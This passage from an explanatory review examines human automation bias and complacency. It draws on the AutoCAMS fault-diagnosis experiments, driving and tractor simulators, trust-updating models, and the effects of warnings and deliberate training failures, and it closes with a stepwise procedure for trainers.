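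The researchers also had no record of how the early-failure group checked before the failure, because the failure came at the first fault. The conclusion that the failure raised their checking therefore relies on the assumption that random assignment made the two groups similar beforehand.

### No sign of decline over two hours

Neither the scores nor the gap between the groups changed significantly from block to block. People who had seen AFIRA fail at the first fault still opened nearly every necessary reading two hours later, after 20 correct diagnoses.

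Reichenbach and colleagues had expected each correct diagnosis to raise trust and gradually reduce checking. Trust did rise in the comparison group over the first three blocks, but checking did not fall significantly. The gap between the groups therefore seems to have opened early and stayed much the same. The failure is less likely to have prevented a decline in one group that occurred in the other. A slow decline could still have gone unnoticed because each group had only 22 people and most scores were close to 100%.

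### Fewer errors, mainly in the short sessions

The table shows how many people in each group followed the final false diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses before the final false one | No early failure | Early failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (half an hour) | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 (two hours) | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 | 2 of 44 |

The people who had experienced an early failure did better in total. By the researchers' chi-squared test, chance alone would produce such an uneven split less than 3% of the time. An exact test, which suits so few errors better, gives about 5%.

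Almost all of the difference comes from the half-hour sessions. In the two-hour sessions the groups differed by only one person, which is no real evidence that an early failure prevents errors two hours later. Nor does it show that the protection wore off. If the protection had been equally strong in both kinds of session, 11 errors would still have split this unevenly between them about one time in six. The evidence that the effect lasted two hours therefore comes almost entirely from the readings people opened rather than the errors they avoided.

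Six of 44 people made the error after five correct diagnoses and five of 44 after 20, although the researchers had expected more errors after the longer run. Among people who had not seen an early failure, the number fell from six to three. Perhaps any carelessness had already set in within the first half hour, or perhaps people did become more careless but also got better at reading the cabin's instruments, and the two changes cancelled out.

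Error rates also varied widely between the two experiments, although the task was much the same. In the first, 18 of 42 people followed a false diagnosis after 18 correct ones. That was about three times the rate in the second experiment among people who met their first failure after 20 correct diagnoses. The exact size of the benefit in any one sample therefore deserves little weight.

### Trust recovers while checking stays high

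In the comparison group, trust in AFIRA started high, rose for three blocks and then dropped sharply to slightly below its starting level after the final false diagnosis.

In the early-failure group, trust fell sharply after the first fault and was still reduced after five correct diagnoses. It recovered slowly over the next ten but never reached the comparison group's level. The final false diagnosis lowered it again.

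Manzey and colleagues estimated that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to regain the trust lost after one false diagnosis. The figure is rough because the last trust rating before the second failure came after 15 correct diagnoses, and the next came after the failure itself.

Checking stayed high while trust recovered, and the researchers concluded that a failure affects behaviour for longer than it affects trust. The students may simply have formed a routine that took little effort to continue. They had also been told to check every diagnosis, and the early failure showed them a good reason to do so.

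### When checking falls back quickly

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) found a different result in *How Can I Trust You?*, a driving experiment with 40 people in a simulated car that kept its own lane and speed on a motorway. The drivers could watch YouTube videos on a tablet but remained responsible for safety. Eye-tracking glasses recorded how they divided their time between the tablet and the driving.

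Each driver completed three drives of about 15 minutes. On the third, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. This happened near the start for half of the drivers and near the end for the others.

Drivers who experienced the early swerves watched the road more after the failure but soon returned to the video. Their monitoring did not differ significantly between the beginning and end of the drive. Their trust took longer to recover than it had taken to fall, but it recovered fully within the drive. Their behaviour returned to normal faster than their trust, whereas in AutoCAMS trust recovered but behaviour stayed changed.

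The two tasks give people different reasons to keep checking. A driver may notice a swerve in peripheral vision and look up, but a false diagnosis looks like a correct one until someone checks the readings. The Berlin students were also told to check every time, while the drivers were allowed to do something else. It may have been reasonable for the drivers to go back to the video after the car had driven well for several minutes.

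In the driving study, Ebinger and colleagues measured monitoring in one-minute periods, so part of the increase was probably an immediate reaction to the swerve. The analysis included only 19 drivers, too few to rule out a small lasting effect. All of them had already completed a drive in heavy rain during which the car drifted towards the lane marking four times, so the swerves were not the first problem they had experienced with the car.

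### Declining checks in a simulated tractor

In *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, Sanchez (2006) had people operate a simulated farm vehicle with a system that warned them of deer ahead. They also had to keep a moving square inside a box with the arrow keys. They could see the view ahead only while holding down the space bar, which disabled the arrow keys. The computer therefore recorded every check for deer, and each check interrupted the task with the square.

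The main experiment had 60 people aged 18 to 24 and 60 aged 65 to 75. For each person, the warning system made 11 errors in an hour. The first ten were either all misses or all false alarms, and the last was the other kind. One third of the participants encountered errors throughout the hour, one third only in the first half and one third only in the second half.

In the group whose errors came in the first half, whether the extra checking lasted depended on the kind of error. Among the younger adults who had experienced ten false alarms, the share who checked an alarm changed little over the next half hour without errors, from about 68% to 60% according to Sanchez's fitted lines. Among those who had experienced ten misses, the share who looked outside while the system was silent fell from about 74% to 45%.

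People in the group whose system made its errors in the second half came to check less, even though they had a chance to learn from failures before the main hour began. During practice, the system had missed one deer and given one false alarm, and messages on the screen had told people when they hit something. The system then worked perfectly for 30 minutes. Averaged over the two groups of younger adults, the share who looked outside while the system was silent fell from about 75% to 20%, and the share who checked an alarm fell from about 90% to 55%.

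This steady decline in checking did not appear in the AutoCAMS logs. Two failures during practice did not prevent it, but they may have slowed it. To find out whether they did, Sanchez would have needed another group that practised with an error-free system.

Several differences could explain why checking lasted in AutoCAMS but declined here. Each look in the tractor interrupted the steering, while an AutoCAMS reading took only one click. Sanchez's participants were told that the system was "very reliable, but not perfect", which is a weaker message than an instruction to check every diagnosis. They also had to decide four times a minute whether to look, whereas the Berlin students had only about five diagnoses to check every half hour. The two-hour persistence of checking in AutoCAMS may therefore depend on checks being easy, infrequent and expected.

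### Two meanings of "first-failure effect"

Many researchers think the first automation failure a person experiences affects them differently from later ones. Wickens and Xu (2002), in *Automation Trust, Reliability and Attention*, reviewed experiments on imperfect automation and separated the costs of the first failure from those of later failures. According to Sanchez, they argued that the first failure can reduce trust and reliance more than later failures do, and that the size of this effect depends largely on what people have been told beforehand. A long period without errors raises people's expectations, so the first error surprises them more.

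The term "first-failure effect" can also mean that people are bad at detecting the first failure, which is a different claim from saying that the failure changes their trust or checking afterwards. Detection depends largely on how closely someone was checking before the failure. A person who overlooks the first failure shows poor detection but does not react to it.

Sanchez cites Molloy and Parasuraman's 1996 experiment in support of the effect. Its participants were less likely to notice a single failure when it came late in a session. This result concerns detection, and because each session had only one failure, it can't show whether people react more strongly to the first failure than to the second.

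Researchers also cite a 2007 experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman as evidence for the first-failure effect. According to Manzey and colleagues, its main finding was that people made less accurate command-and-control decisions when an aid gave them wrong recommendations. Accuracy fell most when the aid recommended one specific best decision. This would support a first-failure effect only if the first wrong recommendation reduced accuracy more than later ones did. Sanchez cites a 2002 experiment by Wickens, Helleberg and Xu as evidence against the effect.

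The Berlin experiment is a fairer test of detection because random assignment determined whether the final false diagnosis was a person's first or second failure. People followed that diagnosis more often when it was their first failure, and Bahner and colleagues' results for misses point the same way. People seem to be worse at catching a first failure than a later one, although the AutoCAMS evidence is strongest when little time has passed between the two.

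### Whether people react more strongly to the first failure

The trust ratings give some support to Wickens and Xu's claim. In the early-failure group, trust fell less after the second false diagnosis than after the first. The timing of the ratings makes this result more convincing, because people rated their trust right after the second failure, but five correct diagnoses came between the first failure and the next rating. But their trust was higher before the first failure, so it had further to fall.

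Sanchez's account of Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment suggests that a failure's effect on trust depends more on the events before it than on whether it is the first. Trust fell significantly when a failure followed a period of reliable operation, but a failure that followed other failures had little effect. Trust even began to rise during a long series of failures, perhaps because people had become used to them. If so, a failure after a long enough period of reliable operation could again cause a strong reaction.

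Evidence about checking is harder to find. The AutoCAMS simulation stopped after the final false diagnosis, so nobody could see whether a second failure would have raised checking further. Sanchez compared how many people looked outside in the 15 seconds before and after each error. The first error came after the half hour without errors, and clearly more younger adults checked alarms after it than before. The increase was three people out of ten in the group with false alarms and five out of ten in the group with misses.

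Sanchez considered this partial evidence for a first-error effect after a long period of reliable service, but the evidence is weak. When the errors began early in the hour, the changes after the first error ranged from three more people checking to four fewer. The theory predicts an increase, so the drop of four shows how much these small groups could vary by chance. These were also not true first failures, because everyone had experienced errors in practice. Looking at all the errors together, Sanchez found no drastic change after each one and thought that people adjusted more gradually.

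### Early and late failures

It is also unclear whether a failure damages trust more early or late in a session. Sanchez's participants reported the lowest trust when the errors came in the second half of the hour, even though everyone experienced the same number of errors. Ebinger and colleagues describe another experiment that found the opposite. Its researchers added up changes in trust during the session, whereas Sanchez used a questionnaire at the end.

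These two methods can disagree about whether an early or a late failure lowers trust more, even if people react to every failure in the same way. Suppose that a failure lowers trust by 3 points and that people regain 1 point between one rating and the next. After an early failure, the successive ratings are 3, 2, 1 and 0 points below normal. The total loss is 6 points, but a questionnaire at the end shows no loss. If the failure comes just before the last rating, the total loss is only 3 points, but the questionnaire shows all of it.

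Ebinger and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each driver's trust ratings from just before and just after the failure. Trust fell by an average of 30.9% after an early failure and 34.6% after a late one, not a significant difference. But with 20 drivers in each group, the true drop after a late failure could plausibly be from about 12 percentage points smaller to 19 points larger than after an early one.

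It would be more useful for a trainer to know whether an early or a late failure leads to more checking afterwards. The Berlin experiment can't show this, because the failure intended to change people's behaviour always came at the first fault. A direct test would give some people a false diagnosis at the start and others the same false diagnosis after ten correct ones, then measure how often each group checks the aid over the same number of later diagnoses.

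## Predicting how much a failure raises checking

An early failure raised checking in AutoCAMS for at least two hours, while most drivers in the simulated car soon went back to their videos. To predict how a failure would affect checking of a different aid, a trainer needs an explanation that covers both results. The main candidate explanations differ on how large the effect should be, how quickly it should fade and what would end it.

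### Weighing the risk against the effort

The simplest explanation is that people check when it is worth the effort:

check if estimated failure rate × loss from an unnoticed failure > cost of a check

Suppose a check takes 20 seconds and always exposes a wrong output, and an unnoticed failure wastes 300 seconds. Checking saves time on average if the failure rate is above 20 ÷ 300, or 1 in 15 (6.7%). If the check exposed only half of the wrong outputs, it would save time only if the failure rate were above 2 in 15.

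People don't know the failure rate, so they have to estimate it from experience. A common model starts from a uniform prior, meaning that before the first output the person considers every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. Their estimate is then:

estimated failure rate = (failures seen + 1) ÷ (outputs seen + 2)

Someone who has seen 20 correct outputs and no failures estimates the chance of failure at 1/22, or 4.5%, and no longer checks. They stopped after the 14th output, when the estimate fell to 1/16. Someone who has seen 20 correct outputs and one failure estimates 2/23, or 8.7%, and keeps checking until they have seen a total of 28 correct outputs.

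One failure therefore postpones the end of checking by 14 correct outputs. If the person was already checking, this number depends only on the loss and the cost (300 ÷ 20 − 1). Their earlier expectations determine when the extra checks happen. In the table, the confident person expects 1 failure in 20, as firmly as if they had seen 20 outputs. The wary person expects 3 in 10, as firmly as if they had seen 10.

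| Expectation at the start | Estimate after 20 correct outputs | Same, plus one failure | Stops checking without a failure | Stops checking with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 4.5% | 8.7% | after 14 correct | after 28 correct |
| Confident | 2.5% | 4.9% | never starts | after 10 correct |
| Wary | 10.0% | 12.9% | after 36 correct | after 50 correct |

An experimenter who measured checking only after 20 correct outputs would find that the failure affected it in the first row but not in the other two. By then, the confident people have stopped checking and the wary people are all still checking, regardless of whether they saw a failure.

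Some older findings fit this account. In the last of four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant, reported in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) found that operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it. Muir and Moray also found that operators monitored automation less the more they trusted it. These are correlations, though, and watching more closely may also give operators more reasons to distrust the automation. Sanchez's tractor study gives some support to the idea that people check less when checking disrupts other work, since each look interrupted the steering and people came to look much less.

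The account predicts checking less well with AutoCAMS. With the rough figures used earlier, a ten-second check against a 60-second wasted repair, checking saves time on average only if the chance of a wrong diagnosis is above 1 in 6. Starting from a uniform prior, a student should have stopped checking after five correct diagnoses, or after ten correct ones if the first diagnosis had been wrong. Yet both groups in the two-hour sessions opened more than 90% of the necessary readings. They must have been considering more than time, perhaps the state of the cabin or the instruction to check every diagnosis.

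If the students considered the loss very large, the model predicts that everyone would keep checking, with or without a failure. The gap of 5.4 percentage points could then come from a few people who cared less about the instruction and kept checking only if they had experienced a failure.

### Letting old failures fade

The formula above gives an old failure the same weight as a recent one. Many models of learning instead let each new output move the estimate by a fixed fraction of the surprise:

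new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (latest outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 for a failure and 0 for a correct output. With a learning rate of 0.1, a person who expects 10% of outputs to be wrong raises that estimate to 19% after a failure, and each correct output then reduces it by a tenth of its current value. With the same limit of 1 in 15, this person stops checking after ten correct outputs, rather than the four it would take without the failure. After 20 correct outputs, the estimate is 2.3% with the failure and 1.2% without it, both far too low to make checking worthwhile.

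Counting and recency-weighted learning also make opposite predictions about how a long run of correct outputs changes the effect of a failure. Under the counting formula, a failure at the first output raises the estimate from 50% to 67%, but a failure after 20 correct outputs raises it by only about 4 percentage points. Under recency-weighted learning, a failure raises the estimate more when it is less expected. With a learning rate of 0.1, a failure raises an estimate of 5% to 14.5%, but an estimate of 50% only to 55%.

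Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment favours recency on this point, because trust fell most when a failure followed reliable operation. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could leave on automatic or control by hand. They rated their trust after each of 60 trials over three days. The experimenters introduced pump faults on trials 26 and 40.

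Lee and Moray used the ratings to develop an equation for how trust changes from trial to trial. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, give its coefficients, rounded here:

trust now = 0.57 × trust on the last trial − 0.74 × fault now + 0.30 × fault on the last trial + 0.062 × performance now − 0.013 × performance on the last trial

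Trust runs from 1 to 10, fault size from 1 to 4 (0 if there is no fault) and performance from 0 to 100. If the largest fault occurs on a single trial and lowers performance by 10 points, trust falls by about 3.6 points. After one good trial, trust is still 0.7 points below where it would have been without the fault, and after two good trials, 0.4 points. Raeth and Reising report that adding earlier trials to the equation did not improve its fit, so older events affect the prediction only through their lasting effect on trust.

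Recovery over a few trials, each a whole run of the plant, isn't necessarily faster than the recovery of trust over roughly 20 correct diagnoses in AutoCAMS, because a whole run probably gave people more evidence than a single diagnosis. A trainer therefore can't take a recovery rate from one aid and apply it to each output of another.

In more recent experiments, 240 students classified ships on a simulated map with an aid's advice. After each ship, they learned whether the advice had been right and then estimated the chance that the next piece of advice would be right. In most conditions the aid's reliability changed without warning, in one case from 90% to 30% and back. Researchers fitted several learning models to each student's estimates. A model that counted all past outputs equally did poorly, because the latest outcome strongly affected the estimates.

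The model that did best overall, and in seven of the eight conditions, assumes that people keep two running estimates, one updated slowly and one updated quickly. In the model, people normally use the slow estimate but switch to the fast one when the two differ a lot.

An example with invented values shows how this could affect checking. Suppose both estimates of the failure rate are 5%, the learning rates are 0.02 and 0.3, and the person switches when the estimates differ by more than 10 percentage points. A failure raises the slow estimate to 6.9% and the fast one to 33.5%, so the person uses the fast one and starts checking. After two correct outputs, the gap is just under 10 points, so the person returns to the slow estimate, now 6.6%, and stops checking. The reaction is strong but brief, much like that of the drivers in the simulated car.

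No single model fitted every student. Some seemed to keep the same estimate until they decided it was wrong, then change it in one jump. Of the students whose data clearly favoured one model, between 7% and 47%, depending on the condition, showed no sign of learning. The same failure may therefore affect some users for many more outputs than others.

These results may exaggerate how quickly the effect of a failure fades in ordinary use. The aid's reliability changed in most conditions, so it was sensible to rely on recent outcomes. The students also got feedback on every output, whereas many users never find out about a failure. Finally, the models describe the students' beliefs about the aid, not whether they would have checked it.

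### Failures that end badly

In the models so far, a failure is the same evidence whether or not it does harm. Yang and colleagues tested whether this is true for people. They showed 75 people a series of pictures, then gave them 40 memory tests, each with one picture they had seen and one they had not. People chose a picture, saw a recommendation from an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and made a final choice. They then learned whether that choice was correct and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

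When a person chose correctly at first and the aid then recommended the wrong picture, trust fell by an average of 5.0 points if the person switched and ended up wrong, and by 3.7 points if they kept their own answer. The aid made the same mistake in both cases. Yang and colleagues interpret the difference as outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out.

The difference is small, and people decided for themselves whether to switch. Those who switched may have trusted the aid more at that moment and so had more trust to lose. Outside the laboratory, people may also learn from a bad outcome how much harm an unnoticed failure can do. In the cost-benefit model, they would then check more even if their estimate of the failure rate stayed the same.

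It is unclear whether trainees learn more from failures they catch or from failures they miss. In AutoCAMS, someone who rejects a false diagnosis loses little, while someone who accepts it sees a repair fail and has to control the cabin by hand. If the outcome effect extends to behaviour, people who accept the false diagnosis should check more afterwards than people who reject it. This is a guess, because Yang and colleagues measured only trust.

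They also found that failures changed trust more than successes did. When people had been right both before and after seeing the recommendation, a wrong recommendation lowered trust by 3.7 points and a correct one raised it by 1.2. Recency-weighted learning could produce this difference even if people aren't especially sensitive to failures. If someone correctly believes that an aid is right 80% of the time, a failure is a surprise of 0.8 and a success a surprise of 0.2, so the failure counts four times as much.

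The same reasoning implies a ratio of about 2 to 1 for an aid that is right 70% of the time and 9 to 1 for one that is right 90%. Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of reliability on the size of the changes, which counts against such a simple explanation.

### The reward for skipping a check

Unlike the learning models, the two feedback loops that the Berlin researchers proposed account for the effort people save by skipping a check. When skipping does no harm, the saved effort rewards further skipping. Manzey and colleagues compare this with "learned carelessness", a concept from Luedtke and Moebus. People can become careless in this way without changing their opinion of the aid, just as a driver may stop looking over their shoulder without concluding that the lane is always empty.

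Only people who skip checks can get this reward. Over 20 correct outputs, someone who skips one check in four gets it about five times, while someone who skips one in fifty probably never does. Small early differences in how often people skip checks should therefore grow. A failure at the start could have a lasting effect because it keeps people checking when they would otherwise have learned that skipping is harmless.

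That would explain why the early-failure group in AutoCAMS kept checking after its trust had largely recovered. The loops also predict that checking in the comparison group would fall faster and faster, and it did not fall significantly. But those students skipped only about five readings each in two hours, so they had few chances to learn that skipping was safe. During the half hour in which the warning system made no errors, Sanchez's participants had to decide about 120 times whether to look, and their checking did decline.

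A computer model can produce complacency without representing trust. Farrell and Lewandowsky's *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a network of simple units whose connections change with experience. The network learns not to respond to a task while automation is handling it. It reproduces the basic complacency effect, the effect of varying reliability, and the effect of returning the task to the operator from time to time.

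This last result is hard to explain by beliefs about the aid, because a period of manual work gives the operator practice in responding but no new evidence about how often the automation fails. If learning not to respond is a large part of complacency, regular manual work might restore some checking without the operator experiencing a failure.

### Checking as a routine

A failure might also make checking routine. Before it, people decide each time whether a diagnosis needs checking. Afterwards, they open the readings whenever a diagnosis appears, without deciding whether to. They would then keep checking even if their trust recovered completely.

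The nearly constant scores in the early-failure group fit this well. AutoCAMS also suits a routine, because the same few readings settle most cases and the alarm clearly signals when to begin, whereas a driver watching a video gets no such signal to look up.

This explanation can fit almost any result, because a routine can be said to have formed whenever checking lasts and not to have formed whenever it fades. To be useful, it has to predict which tasks will produce a routine and how many repetitions that takes. Neither can be determined from the AutoCAMS data, because checking was already high in the first block.

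People who check out of routine may also keep clicking without paying attention, as with the Berlin students who opened every necessary reading and still could not report what they had seen.

### Does trust have to fall for checking to rise?

Trust rose in both two-hour groups, but checking did not fall significantly in either, as it should have done if it simply followed trust. This is the best evidence, though weaker than it first appears, that trust alone does not control checking.

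One reason is that the early-failure group's trust never quite reached the comparison group's level. The early-failure group also checked more throughout, as a trust-based account predicts. The sessions were also too short, and the scores too close to 100%, to rule out a slow decline.

Another reason is that beliefs can change a great deal without affecting a yes-or-no decision. If the aid's first output is wrong, the person with the uniform prior and the limit of 1 in 15 estimates a failure rate of 67%. The estimate falls to 25% after five correct outputs, 11% after 15 and 8.7% after 20. They still check every one of these outputs, because the estimate stays above their limit of 6.7%. An experimenter would see trust recovering while checking stayed high, even though belief controlled checking throughout.

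The comparison group's behavior is harder to explain with this model. With the same prior and the same limit, the model predicts that its members would stop checking after 14 correct diagnoses, during the third block, but most clearly did not. Assuming a larger loss would explain that, but it would also delay the point at which a failure makes any difference. The cost-benefit model can therefore explain the Berlin results only if people differed in what they expected or in how much they thought was at stake.

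In AutoCAMS, the instruction to check every diagnosis probably accounted for most of the checking, and the failure added a little among people who would otherwise have checked less than instructed. When no one requires checking, it is safer to predict, as recency-weighted learning does, that checking will rise sharply after a failure and then decline as correct outputs accumulate. The decline should come sooner when checks take more effort, because a smaller drop in the estimated failure rate is then enough to make checking no longer worthwhile.

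An experiment could test whether people keep checking because they fear another failure or out of routine. After a long run of correct diagnoses, the experimenters would tell everyone, truthfully, that the aid would make no more errors that day, and let them choose whether to check. People who check because they fear another failure should stop at once, while those who check out of routine should continue, at least for a while. Similarly, the experimenters could make each reading slower to open to test how the time checking takes affects whether people check.

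## Training with deliberate failures compared with warnings

A warning takes a minute, while a deliberate failure requires a simulator or some other safe copy of the work, and someone has to design the failure and watch how the trainee responds. If the instruction to check every diagnosis accounted for most of the checking in AutoCAMS, deliberate failures may not be worth the extra effort. In the Berlin experiments, everyone received the warning and some people also experienced failures, so the experiments measure what failures add to a warning but cannot show what failures would do in place of one.

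### False diagnoses during training

In the 2006 study by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, trainees who had experienced false diagnoses later checked more than those who had only been warned. According to Bahner and colleagues, the extra checking was limited to AFIRA's diagnoses. In an exploratory analysis, the same people looked at the cabin no more often while AFIRA was silent.

A 2008 journal article appears to give the full account of this experiment, which had 24 participants. The researchers found clear evidence that participants checked too little, and those who followed a false diagnosis tended to be more complacent. Training with failures reduced complacency significantly but did not remove it. The researchers recommended such training to lower the risk, and accepted that some would remain.

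The experiment is much weaker evidence about errors, because only five participants, about a fifth, followed a false diagnosis. If there were 12 people in each group, the difference between the groups would be statistically significant only if all five were in the same group. A split of four to one could easily be due to chance.

Bahner and colleagues' experiment on misses suggests that a warning can have little effect. The experimenters had explicitly warned all 23 participants to cross-check AFIRA, and none had encountered a false diagnosis in training. When AFIRA gave one at the end of the session, 17 participants followed it. About four in five of those 17 had skipped at least part of the check.

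Training with false diagnoses can explain at most part of the lower error rate among the 24 earlier participants. Even if all five errors came from 12 people who had received only the warning, the error rate in that group would be 42%, still well below the 74% in the experiment on misses, so something else about the people or the task must also have differed.

### A test one week later

In a 2016 experiment, 45 people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process-control task with an automatic system for repairing faults. The system worked perfectly for one group. For the second, it detected every fault but sometimes named the wrong cause, and for the third, it sometimes failed to detect a fault. A week later, everyone returned for a three-hour test that included a false diagnosis and a miss.

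False diagnoses led to many more errors than misses did. People who had trained with misses showed very high automation bias when the system gave a false diagnosis. This fits Bahner and colleagues' finding that misses in training did not make people check diagnoses more. Experiencing a failure evidently does not make people careful about everything the aid does.

Both lines of research suggest that training with failures affects trust only temporarily. In AutoCAMS, trust mostly recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses. In the 2016 experiment, the training groups began the test with different levels of trust, and the differences disappeared during the session. But everyone experienced failures in that test, so the groups may have converged because people trained without failures lost trust, rather than because the others regained it.

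The two lines of research are harder to compare on checking. The Berlin researchers counted the readings people opened and found a benefit within hours of the failure. The main findings a week later concern errors, and the researchers concluded only that failures in training have some consequences. Neither experiment is good evidence that such training makes people better at the task as a whole. There is also little evidence on whether a single session of deliberate failures still protects people a week later.

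### Orders, labels and explanations

Linda Skitka's group at the University of Illinois at Chicago worked with Kathleen Mosier on automation bias for four years with NASA funding. Skitka's final report on that work, *Automation*, described several experiments in which students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. An automated aid told them when a gauge or the map required a button press.

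In one experiment, 40 of the 80 students had an automated aid. The experimenters told these students that the aid could miss events and give wrong directions, but that the gauges and map were always right. The students still followed an average of 3.9 of the aid's six wrong directions, and only one student followed none.

These students underrated the aid, estimating afterwards that about 82% of its directions were correct when 94% were. The warning, or the errors they had noticed, had left them with a rather low opinion of it, yet most of them still followed it when it contradicted an instrument they knew to be accurate. Students who thought the aid had failed more often made fewer errors, but this correlation doesn't show that a low opinion of the aid prevents errors, because noticing a failure both prevents an error and raises the student's estimate of how often the aid failed.

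A further experiment tested briefings instead, with 144 students working either alone or in pairs. The experimenters told all of them that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, then gave each student one of three briefings before a five-minute practice session and four simulated flights.

| Briefing | Wrong directions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
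| You must check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.31 |
| You must check, and here are the errors people make with such aids and how to avoid them | 2.59 |

Crews whose briefing explained the errors made about a third fewer of them than crews given the mildest briefing. Skitka reported that the explanation did significantly better than both of the other briefings, and that the order to check did not significantly help by itself. The published averages and spreads support the comparison with the mildest briefing well, but they give less support to the comparison with the plain order. If the 96 crews were equally divided among the briefings, a simple test shows that chance would produce a gap as large as the one between the order (3.31 errors) and the explanation (2.59) about one time in seven. The order and the explanation may each have reduced errors.

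Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" next to every direction from the aid, but it made no difference. The label appeared beside correct and incorrect directions alike, so students could not use it to decide when to check, and they may soon have stopped reading it. Working in pairs did not help either.

The students made an average of 1.85 omission errors out of a possible six, and none of the briefings reduced that number. Those who had heard the full explanation knew to watch the gauges even when the aid was silent, but nothing on the screen reminded them at the right moment, whereas when the aid gives a direction, a person can at least question it.

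*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) linked automation bias to a general human tendency to avoid mental effort. That would explain why simply ordering people to check has little effect, since an order doesn't reduce the effort of checking. An explanation may work better because it gives people a reason to make the effort. But none of the briefings included a deliberate training failure, so the experiment did not test whether explanations work better than failures.

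### Warnings about error and about responsibility

Warnings had a more favourable result in a study of personnel selection. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose job applicants using a dashboard that summarised the applicants' data and recommended some of them. Some participants received only general information about the system. Others also learned that it could make errors, or that they were responsible for the decision.

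People who had heard about errors checked the recommendations more intensively, but people who had heard about their responsibility did not. Kupfer and colleagues had not expected the second result, which is surprising because Skitka's students made more errors when they felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility. Perhaps people already knew that the decision was theirs. Reminding them of this also gives them no reason to suspect that the recommendation might be wrong.

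Participants who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, but this may be because conscientious people both check more and judge applicants better. Participants who heard about errors also rated their own decisions more highly, but this is weak evidence that the decisions were better.

This result is compatible with the Berlin experiments. Kupfer and colleagues' control group heard nothing specific about errors, so they measured the effect of a warning. Both Berlin groups received the warning, so the difference between them came from the failure. A warning can increase checking, and a failure can then increase it further.

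The evidence on warnings about generative AI is less encouraging. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people respond to hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements in an AI system's output. It reports that general warnings, the kind organisations can most easily add, had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, medical students took diagnostic advice from ChatGPT just as readily with the usual on-screen notice that it can make mistakes as without it. In another, information about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of the specific falsehoods they read.

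Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising. They helped people detect errors and rely on the system more appropriately across three kinds of task. Such a description gives people a reason to check and also reduces the work of checking, because they can concentrate on the outputs most likely to be wrong. Blanchard and colleagues caution that the evidence is still limited.

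The difference between the personnel experiment and the review may be partly due to what was measured. Kupfer and colleagues measured checking, while the experiment with medical students measured whether people took the advice. A warning could lead people to look at more information but still accept the same answers, either because the information is hard to interpret or because they don't take it in. All 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues classified examined reliance on the AI, but only six examined verification. Many general warnings may therefore have had small effects on checking that nobody recorded.

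### Reducing a bias that training cannot prevent

These findings seem to conflict with Parasuraman and Manzey's well-known conclusion, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". But Manzey also co-authored the Berlin training experiments, so he probably did not mean that training has no effect.

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "prevented". Skitka's best briefing lowered commission errors from 64% to 43% of opportunities, a useful reduction but far from prevention. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, an early failure also reduced these errors without eliminating them. A chemical plant manager might welcome the training but still be unable to accept the remaining risk.

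The reviewers also distinguished automation bias, the omission and commission errors people make with imperfect aids, from complacency. Their only claim about complacency was that people cannot overcome it "with simple practice". Practice with an aid that always works gives people no reason to check, so that claim is compatible with a finding that deliberate failures increase checking.

More checking may not eliminate errors. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, about a fifth of those who accepted the false diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to refute it. Training that persuades people to open readings does not address this problem unless it also teaches them to compare the readings with the aid's diagnosis.

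Deliberate failures make people check more in the hours afterwards, and a detailed explanation of the errors can reduce some of them. Simply telling people to check, or constantly displaying a notice that the aid may be wrong, has little effect in most of the experiments. Nobody has compared the combination of failures and explanations with each on its own, so it is unknown how much the combination reduces errors.

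### A procedure for trainers

The steps below largely follow the Berlin training but add an explanation after the failure. In the Berlin experiments, only the deliberate failure varied between the groups. The other steps have been used before and there are reasons for including them, but no experiment described here has shown what would happen without them.

1. **Teach the task without the aid.** The Berlin trainees learned to find faults by hand before they met AFIRA. A person who doesn't know what the readings look like under different faults cannot use them to test a diagnosis, however willing they are to check. If a trainee fails to find faults unaided, or opens the right readings but cannot say which causes they rule out, more practice is necessary before the aid comes in. A deliberate failure at this stage would show only that the trainee cannot yet do the job.

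2. **Warn trainees, and be specific.** Tell them that the aid can be wrong, describe the errors people make with it, and demonstrate the check. Skitka's results and the research on descriptions of AI failures favour this over a general reminder. The warning also makes the later failure a fair exercise, since trainees know that one may come. Nobody has tested whether deliberate failures work without it. Trainees who can repeat the warning but leave readings unopened on the next few outputs have understood it without acting on it, so a trainer should watch what they do and not rely on a quiz.

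3. **Let the aid work correctly for a while.** This gives trainees a realistic idea of the aid and gives the trainer a record of how each of them checks before the failure. A failure at the very first fault still had an effect in the second Berlin experiment, so a run of correct outputs is not essential, and nobody has shown that it makes the lesson stronger. If everyone checks everything during this period, they may simply be waiting for the trick. The record then describes their behaviour in training and may be a poor guide to their behaviour at work.

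4. **Insert a failure that the check would expose.** This step has the best support, because it is the one that the Berlin experiments tested. The details are a matter of judgement. If the available readings don't contradict the aid, careful trainees will accept the wrong output along with careless ones and may conclude that checking is pointless. If the output is absurd, trainees will reject it without opening a reading and may come to expect that errors are always obvious. Either pattern in the record means that the trainer should redesign the failure.

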